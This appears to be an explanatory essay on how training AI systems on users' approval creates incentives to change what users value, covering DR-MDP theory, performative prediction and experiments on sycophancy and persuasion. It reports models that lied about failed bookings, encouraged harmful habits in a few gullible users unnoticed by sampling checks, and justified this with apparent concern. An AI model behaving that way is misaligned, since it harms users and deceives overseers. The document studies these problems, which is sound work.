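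Even if these numbers measure how good each moment is for Bob, they show that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if we can compare points from one self with points from another. Carroll and colleagues give a second example that shows why this matters. A person's original self gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. Their influenced self gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both selves prefer the system to do nothing, yet doing nothing for three steps earns only 15 points of real-time reward, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises this total therefore overrides a preference both selves share, because the influenced self gives more points to both actions.

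**Final reward** favours influence most strongly, because Bob's initial objection doesn't count once he has changed his mind. With no early penalty to offset, influence scores higher even with a horizon of one step. Showing the material earns 100, since the Bob who judges it is already a believer, while doing nothing earns 10. If ordinary Bob hated the material ten times as much, at −1,000, real-time reward would favour influence only with a horizon of at least thirteen steps, but the final-reward totals would not change.

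Optimising for predicted endorsement is a version of final reward, because the system's actions help shape the person who gives the final approval. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF also resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. The resemblance is loose because it depends on treating each word as a step that may sway the reader. They note that if each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like an objective with a horizon of one step.

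**Initial reward** judges outcomes by the person's starting values, so the system gains nothing by changing the standard, but it can lock the person into those values. The system leaves Bob alone if he starts with his ordinary outlook, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he starts as a believer. If he stops believing along the way, the best policy is to turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie values at the outset, including some unhealthy ways of thinking. It could encourage those thoughts even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

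Optimising for initial reward can also drive people away from their original values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but the life of a poet would make him averse to it. An assistant optimising for his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step of that life is worth −10 by his later values. It has no incentive to change his values, but the life he originally wanted changes them anyway.

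### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that influencing the person increases total reward once the system has enough time to make up for the reward it loses by doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their theorem covers DR-MDPs with two preference states and no randomness in how the world or the person responds. It assumes that one action in a reachable state moves the person permanently from the first preference state to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, then every optimal policy influences the person for any sufficiently long horizon.

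The proof works because the loss from influencing someone is limited, while the gains keep adding up. If influence lowers the total score by C points and then raises it by g points per step, the gains make up for the loss after about C/g steps. Suppose soothing Alice's worries lowers her satisfaction by a total of 6 points in the first few days, because the messages annoy her, and then makes each later day 0.1 points more satisfying. The gains make up for the loss after about 60 days. If the daily gain were only 0.01 points, this would still take less than two years. An assistant designed to serve someone for a decade could therefore have an incentive to cause changes that barely improve its daily score.

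The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad for the person, since learning to read would also meet its conditions. It also doesn't cover influence that wears off. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence becomes possible at two steps, becomes optimal at six, and stops being optimal at sixteen because its benefits fade. Finally, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real training process may never find.

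Making a system optimise over a shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence but can encourage others. A system that plans over one conversation can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing someone. But it can also ignore losses that the influence causes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but gradually makes people lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always serves clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Yet a horizon long enough to prevent clickbait could let the system learn how to make people addicted, so no single horizon is safe against both.

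Short planning horizons are even less useful when the system's target is later approval. Suppose an assistant picks one message at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted approval in six months. That prediction already includes the message's effects on Alice over those months, even though the assistant may appear to plan only one step ahead.

Repeated retraining can extend this further. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each video by the predicted length of the whole viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Suppose engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, measure the resulting sessions and retrain the predictor on them. Measuring the sessions shows how good the current policy is, and choosing the videos with the best new predictions improves it. Reinforcement learning uses the same two steps to find policies that are best in the long run. If the predictions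 are accurate enough, the short-sighted recommender therefore ends up behaving like one that plans the whole session. In practice, the predictions are imperfect, viewers change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how close real systems come to behaving this way.

### When retraining confirms the change

In the meal example, retraining on fresh feedback would hide the system's drift from what people originally wanted instead of revealing it. The company surveys its subscribers after six months of persuasion, and 90% say they are happy with ready meals. Whether the company uses the survey to update its forecasts or to learn a new reward model, it will conclude that people want ready meals. If it then optimises for these new preferences, it has an incentive to keep people as they are.

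The usual remedy for outdated feedback is to learn only from recent feedback. This makes the problem worse, because the system discards the old ratings, which are its only evidence that people used to want something else.

This kind of loop is studied in research on performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it, or acting on it, affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when an app predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers fill it as a result.

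Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their framework with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to approval. Suppose an app tells dieters how likely they are to be glad if they give up, and that a high figure makes people somewhat more comfortable with giving up:

actual approval = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%).

The app first forecasts that 70% of people will be glad, and 74% are. Its developers retrain it to forecast 74%, and 74.8% are glad. They retrain it again, and 74.96% are glad. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point when the model's effect on the data is weak enough, given some technical conditions on how the developers measure error.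 With stronger effects, retraining may never settle.

At 75%, further retraining would change nothing, and the app would seem to measure people's feelings accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. Only a comparison with people who never saw a forecast would reveal the effect of showing one.

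### Steering as a way to predict well

The stable forecast doesn't even have the smallest error. The table compares three forecasts by average squared error, a standard measure that here counts each person as 1 if they are glad and 0 if they aren't.

| Forecast shown | Actual approval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecast of about 83% has the lowest error, although it overstates approval by more than six points. Exaggerating pushes actual approval further from 50%, which makes each person's answer easier to guess, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. If developers tested different forecasts on users and kept the one with the lowest error, they would arrive at 83% without meaning to influence anyone.

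Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as two ways to be good at prediction. Let m be a new model and m₀ the model currently in use, and write Risk(m, D(m₀)) for the error of m on the data that m₀ produces. The error that m will have once developers deploy it is then

Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(m₀)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(m₀))].

The first term falls when the model fits people better as they are now (learning), and the term in brackets falls when deploying the model makes people easier to predict (steering). The equation is true by definition, but it shows why a low error after deployment doesn't prove that a system has learned more about people, since it might have changed them.

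*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) points out that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to objectives other than accuracy. In the meal example, learning would mean finding out which dishes people like, and steering would mean persuading them to like ready meals. The objective affects which way the system steers people. Maximising accuracy rewards it for making them predictable, whether they end up pleased or displeased, while maximising approval rewards it for making them easy to please, which could even make them less predictable in other ways.

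How much a company can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and colleagues call this the company's performative power and define it as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause. They prove that when this power is low, a company can do little better than learn from the data it already has. In their model of a market where people adapt to a company's predictions, personalisation increases performative power and competition reduces it. Two companies offering interchangeable services may have none. An assistant that has years of Alice's history and adapts every message to her is at the other extreme, particularly if she would lose that history by switching to a competitor.

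People often couldn't detect steering by checking forecasts against what happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, no matter how its predictions affect the outcome. Its record can match what happened so well that it seems to have had no influence. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them would change the economy.

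Such predictions may still be useless. Suppose dieters are so suggestible that when the app tells them their chance of being glad, that becomes their true chance. If it tells everyone 50%, half of them are glad, so the app is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate who will be glad. Telling everyone 100% would also be perfectly accurate, because all of them would be glad, and so would telling everyone 0%, because none would. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these futures to the other.

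*Goodhart's law* is the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It fits part of the meal example, because high approval no longer shows that the company gave people what they wanted. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as a new name for the law. The forecast of approval in the meal example never becomes less accurate, so a company watching for a failing measure would notice nothing wrong.

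### Three routes to the same change

Suppose Alice has given up her diet after months of using an assistant, and is glad she did. The assistant could have influenced her in three distinct ways, each of which calls for a different remedy.

**Deliberate manipulation.** The assistant may have worked out that Alice would be easier to satisfy without the diet, and chosen its messages to make her give it up. A company could also instruct it to do this. In either case, an investigator might find the plan in the assistant's reasoning or the company's instructions.

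The assistant may have no plan to change anyone and may not detect that it is doing so. Training favoured soothing replies because they earned higher approval. In that case, searching for manipulative intentions would find nothing, so developers would have to change what training rewards or test how the replies affect people.

Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly enough to include such cases. Some earlier definitions applied only when a system could gain by controlling the person's preferences. Under the broader definition, even an objective that rewards only random behaviour can create an influence incentive. Random behaviour would sometimes expose Bob to conspiracy theories, so the best policy for that objective would change him, even though changing him earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because side effects can be just as harmful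 as influence that the objective rewards directly.

**A prediction can fulfil itself without optimisation.** The assistant may have told Alice that most people like her give up within three months and feel better for it. It made this forecast by fitting old data, with no reward for her approval. Alice concluded that giving up was normal and did so. Changing the reward wouldn't help here, because the assistant wasn't seeking her approval. The forecast's effect depends on who sees it and what they do with it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can affect them. If the assistant had kept its forecast private and not acted on it, the forecast could not have influenced Alice.

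Predictions that change their own outcome aren't always a problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people often predict illness in order to prevent it. If Alice's assistant predicted that she was about to give up and offered her an easier diet, the prediction could turn out wrong because the offer helped her.

These routes can also combine. A forecast made only to summarise old data may increase approval when people see it. If developers then train the assistant on approval, it will learn to show that forecast more often.

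### The objection from teaching

Good teachers also change the people who judge them. Suppose only 10% of students would choose to study poetry, but 90% are glad afterwards that they did. These are the same figures as in the example of persuading people to want ready meals, yet few of us would say the teacher had done anything wrong. If it were always objectionable to change the people who judge you, education, therapy and much of friendship would be objectionable too.

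The objection is right about influence in general. Carroll and colleagues accept it, noting that beneficial influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also reuse the numbers from Bob's case in an example where influence looks much more attractive. Diana is tired and on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would favour the nudge, though some would say the trainer should respect what Diana wants while she is tired.

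Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on these numbers gives the same result for both. Maximising final reward means influencing both people, while maximising initial reward means leaving both alone if Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and Diana starts tired. Someone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but not Bob must be relying on something the numbers don't include, such as whether the material is true, or whether the person could see what the system was doing and refuse.

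That is why the objection doesn't make predicted endorsement a sound objective. An AI tutor might have to choose between two courses. One is demanding, and 85% of students approve of it afterwards. The other flatters students into thinking that they already understand the subject, and 90% approve. Both courses change the students who judge them. A system that maximises later approval picks the flattering course, for the same reason that it chose ready meals.

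A good human teacher wants students to be happy with the course but also able to read a difficult poem by the end, and would be embarrassed by good reviews from students who had learned nothing. The tutor's designers likewise need a standard besides later approval to prefer the demanding course, and accounts of legitimate value change differ on what that standard should be. Objectives that limit the tutor's influence would remove some of the incentive to flatter, but an outright ban on changing students' standards would also rule out the demanding course.

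## Evidence that feedback-trained systems influence what people approve

The meal company is hypothetical, and a real training process may never find the policy that an incentive favours. Evidence from real systems bears on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Systems trained on approval learn to win approval.
- Talking to AI systems changes people's views.
- Systems trained on approval change people's views because doing so wins approval.

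The last claim matters most for predicted endorsement, and it doesn't follow from the other two. An assistant could learn to flatter Alice without changing what she thinks of her diet. It could also talk her out of the diet for reasons unrelated to her ratings, such as a view it learned from its training text.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

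| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful habit the user wanted to indulge | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
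| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Most of this influence is flattery or lying, but some of it comes close to changing what people want. After a failed booking, the model sometimes asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather. Someone who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain about the failed booking. In the advice task, the model earned better ratings by persuading undecided users to do something they then enjoyed.

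In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

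The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that someone looking for a plan to manipulate users might find only apparent concern for them.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce such strategies when they earn better ratings, as simulations of recommender systems had also suggested. The experiments don't show how often the strategies would work on people. Williams and colleagues call the advice task unrealistic because the simulated users always had a good experience if they did the harmful thing. The conversations were also very short, and training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce clearly more harmful behaviour.

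Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real evaluators, published at about the same time. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can teach models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Those models earn approval by changing what someone believes about one answer, not what they value.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

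OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet and relied on the positive results. The company later called this the wrong decision. User ratings had helped shape the model, and similar ratings then made it look like an improvement.

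The episode is good evidence that real users' ratings can make a deployed model too agreeable. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also didn't report whether the update changed anyone's views.

However, human ratings don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) covers three datasets of people's choices between replies. In one from Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in a dataset that sampled people from five countries.

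The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in the five-country dataset. So what a model learns from ratings depends heavily on who gives them and what they are rating.

A model can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant with years of Alice's history might therefore agree with her too readily even if nobody had trained it on her approval.

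### Experiments on people's judgements

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophantic advice affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds.

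People who discussed their own conflicts with the supportive chatbot then rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. Participants in those experiments wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

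These results compare support with criticism, so they don't show how far support alone changed anyone's mind. In the third experiment, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers didn't include a neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

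The results also don't show that participants gave higher ratings because their views had changed. People enjoy being agreed with, so participants might have rated the supportive chatbot just as highly if their view of the conflict had stayed the same.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested language models designed to persuade people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's. The most effective of the eight persuasion strategies was to give people a lot of information, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on average.

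One part of this research closely resembles the danger described in the last section. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This increased persuasion by an average of 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

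The experiments show that a system can learn from conversations which replies will change people's views, and use this to change real people's views more. Its target was movement towards an assigned position rather than approval. If a designer replaced that target with later approval, the system would optimise for predicted endorsement.

Personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. But the models had at most each person's initial views and some demographic and political details, much less than an assistant might learn about Alice in a year. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

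### Experiments on values

Two smaller experiments measured something closer to values than political opinions or judgements about a quarrel. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the actions with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 6.8 for actions the first chatbot had defended, and barely changed for actions discussed with the neutral one.

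The design is a reason for some caution, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where noisy ratings tend to move anyway. It argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but ratings in the neutral condition started much closer to the middle, so they had less room to show it.

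*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations of ten minutes or less with a language model shifted people's reported priorities towards values about their own lives and away from values about other people. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with people who saw AI material without interacting with it. It appeared with all three models in the experiment and had weakened by the next task. Even a brief shift could matter if people make a decision during the conversation. It could also distort a check on someone's values. If Alice's assistant discusses her diet and then asks what she cares about, the discussion may affect her answer.

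In most of these experiments, the systems flattered or persuaded people because researchers instructed them to. The experiments are good evidence that what a system says can change people, but not that training on approval would lead a system to flatter or persuade them.

### Models that argue for their own side

An assistant can steer people without seeking their approval. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user said which side they leaned towards and asked for help thinking it through.

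The model's replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases when the user disagreed with the side the model had chosen, compared with 16% when the user agreed with it. Of all the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 was more inclined to argue for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually gave no verdict. In three models whose internal workings they could access, the researchers also altered the signal associated with disagreeing with the user. This reversed the advice in two of them, which is strong evidence that the model's own position had influenced what it said.

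Pradhan and colleagues measured only the models' replies, using other language models as judges. No people took part, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. The researchers note that experiments on whether models change people's minds have had mixed results, and that the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect. Still, given their findings, if people who talk to an assistant for months drift towards its opinions, training on approval may not be the cause.

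### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. Their study, from Anthropic and two other institutions, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

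- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that someone is persecuting them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote.

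More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

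These figures measure the risk of harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no cases in which a user had adopted a value judgement that wasn't really their own, but their method would miss most such cases. It examined each conversation separately and usually counted a case only if the user expressed regret before the conversation ended, which someone whose values had sincerely changed would not do.

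Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs.

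The data don't show that people approve at first and change their minds once they have acted on the advice, because the researchers did not collect a second rating from the same people. They also identified many of the low-rated cases through expressions of regret, which makes low ratings unsurprising. Someone who sent the assistant's message and was happy with the result would probably not have counted as a case. The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that a later rating won't reveal a problem if the person still believes what the assistant told them.

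The study also tested whether training would reward disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Choosing by its scores neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies by much, although users' ratings favoured risky conversations.

### Changes over weeks and months

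Harmful influence might take longer than one conversation to appear. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others had no chatbot.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as the neutral chatbot's users did. The study found no effect on intellectual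 humility.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Sycophancy therefore seems both to win approval and to make people somewhat more inclined to turn to the system. That inclination would increase the system's future approval, so this is probably the closest experimental evidence to the worry about Alice. But the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, so it hadn't learned that making people want its advice would improve its ratings.

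*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also examines whether using AI makes people want more of it. In two experiments, sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Because participants made that choice immediately afterwards, the researchers then designed a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation. The longer experiment still focuses on preferences for AI, not on values more generally.

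Other long studies are similarly narrow. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed users for a year but measured problematic use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of this research, explains that randomised trials are best for establishing causes, while field studies are more realistic. None of this work tracks people's values for months while they use a system trained on their approval.

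### From approval to changed values

The evidence is much stronger for some links in the chain than for others.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training on approval makes a system more agreeable | Observed in GPT-4o and in simulations |
| Conversations with AI change people's judgements | Observed in randomised experiments, with some effects lasting weeks |
| People approve more because their judgements have changed | The two occur together, but nobody has shown that one causes the other |
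| A system trained on approval learns to change people because this earns approval | Observed with simulated users, and with real evaluators only for beliefs about whether an answer is right |
| This process changes a person's values over months | Not observed |

The observed links do not establish the whole chain from training on feedback to changes in what people value. If flattery pleases people immediately, a system can earn high ratings without changing anyone's values. Most ratings also come soon after a reply, so training on them does little to reinforce slow kinds of influence.

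That could change if companies reward later approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the withdrawn update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But rewarding satisfaction measured months later could also encourage systems to slowly influence what people approve of, as in the meal example.

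## Estimating and limiting the preference change a system causes

A company that rewards its system for later approval needs to know how the system will change people, ideally before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences, then penalising it for departing from shifts they consider fairly safe. Designers therefore don't need a theory of which changes are good, but the method also penalises good changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

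### Simulating users under a new recommender

At each step, a recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The company has records of slates and choices but never observes anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records.

1. The network reads a user's past slates and choices, and outputs a probability for each preference state the user may be in now.
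2. An assumed choice model turns those probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. It is a version of the softmax rule, so people usually pick items that suit them.
3. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

To predict how a new recommender would change Alice's preferences, the designers start with her real history. The new recommender produces a slate, the network predicts the probability of each choice she could make, and the program draws one choice at random using those probabilities. It adds this simulated choice to her history and repeats the process. The designers run the simulation many times to see how her preferences would probably change.

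Alice's current preferences may already reflect the old recommender's influence, so the researchers also train a network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices. They can then simulate how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the start.

### Natural shifts and the penalty

The simplest reference point is the user's initial preferences, but people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, "natural" preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could take in everything available and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations, which at least removes the recommender's choices.

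Let E be how well the items a user picks suit their preferences at the time, which the paper calls engagement. Let I be how well the same items suit the user's initial preferences, and N how well they suit the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations. The penalised objective is

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. If both are ⅓, this simplifies to (E + I + N)/3. That matches the experiments, which gave the three scores equal weight. The recommender has to please the user it is producing, the user it started with and the user that random recommendations would have produced.

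### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preference and −1 if it points the opposite way.

Users start out at around 130°. They tend to adopt preferences that they expect the recommendations to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80°, and especially near 270°, choose more consistently, which makes them easier to satisfy. With random recommendations, most users drift towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drives them to 270° instead, 140° from where they began.

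The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The first two columns of results are for a recommender trained on the simulated users themselves. The last two are for a recommender trained on the network's imitation of those users, which is what a real company would have to use.

| Items judged by | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty, learned model | Penalty, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
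| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, users are well satisfied with items that they would have found no better than neutral under their initial preferences. The penalty reduces engagement by about 30% and raises the score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. This increase is expected, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise that score. The useful findings are the size of the trade-off and that most of the improvement remains when the recommender trains on the learned model.

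With the penalty, the items also suit users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 compared with 5.28). This is a mild form of the problem with optimising for initial reward, where a system keeps catering to preferences the user no longer has.

A recommender that planned only one step ahead shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, but less far. The items it recommended scored 1.99 when judged by users' initial preferences.

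### What the estimates depend on

The method needs the assumed choice model because different preferences can lead to the same choices. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates remained close to the best possible, but larger inaccuracies made them worse. A wrong choice model also tended to predict choices less well, so a company could compare several models on its own data. But this comparison can't detect an error that leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, if Alice usually taps the first item on the list because it is first, a model that attributes this to her tastes may still predict her next tap perfectly.

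Using simulated users also made the task easier. For half the training data, the recommender showed a random mix of content 80% of the time, so the network was trained on conditions close to those it later had to simulate. A commercial platform has little reason to show people random items, so it would have to extrapolate or run an experiment. The researchers also designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, so the results are not evidence of how often real recommenders do this.

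The learned model's errors were largest for the unpenalised recommender, where accuracy mattered most. The three scores in the first column add up to 6.33, but the learned model's estimate was 8.91. It still ranked the unpenalised recommender below the penalised one. But a company using a fixed threshold for acceptable influence might have approved a system that it would have rejected using the true figures.

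An assistant like Alice's would be harder to simulate than a recommender, because it writes its own messages instead of picking from a catalogue. The model would have to predict how she responds to any message, and simulations of individuals have so far been poor at predicting how people respond to different treatments.

### Judging by natural preferences, or ruling out influence

Dynamic Reward MDPs are models in which a person's reward function can change. In their 2024 work on these models, Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as an objective in its own right. A designer would apply this objective in three steps.

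1. Estimate the probability of each preference state θ at each time t if the system did nothing.
2. Score each of the system's actions by every preference state, weighted by those probabilities.
3. Choose the policy with the highest total.

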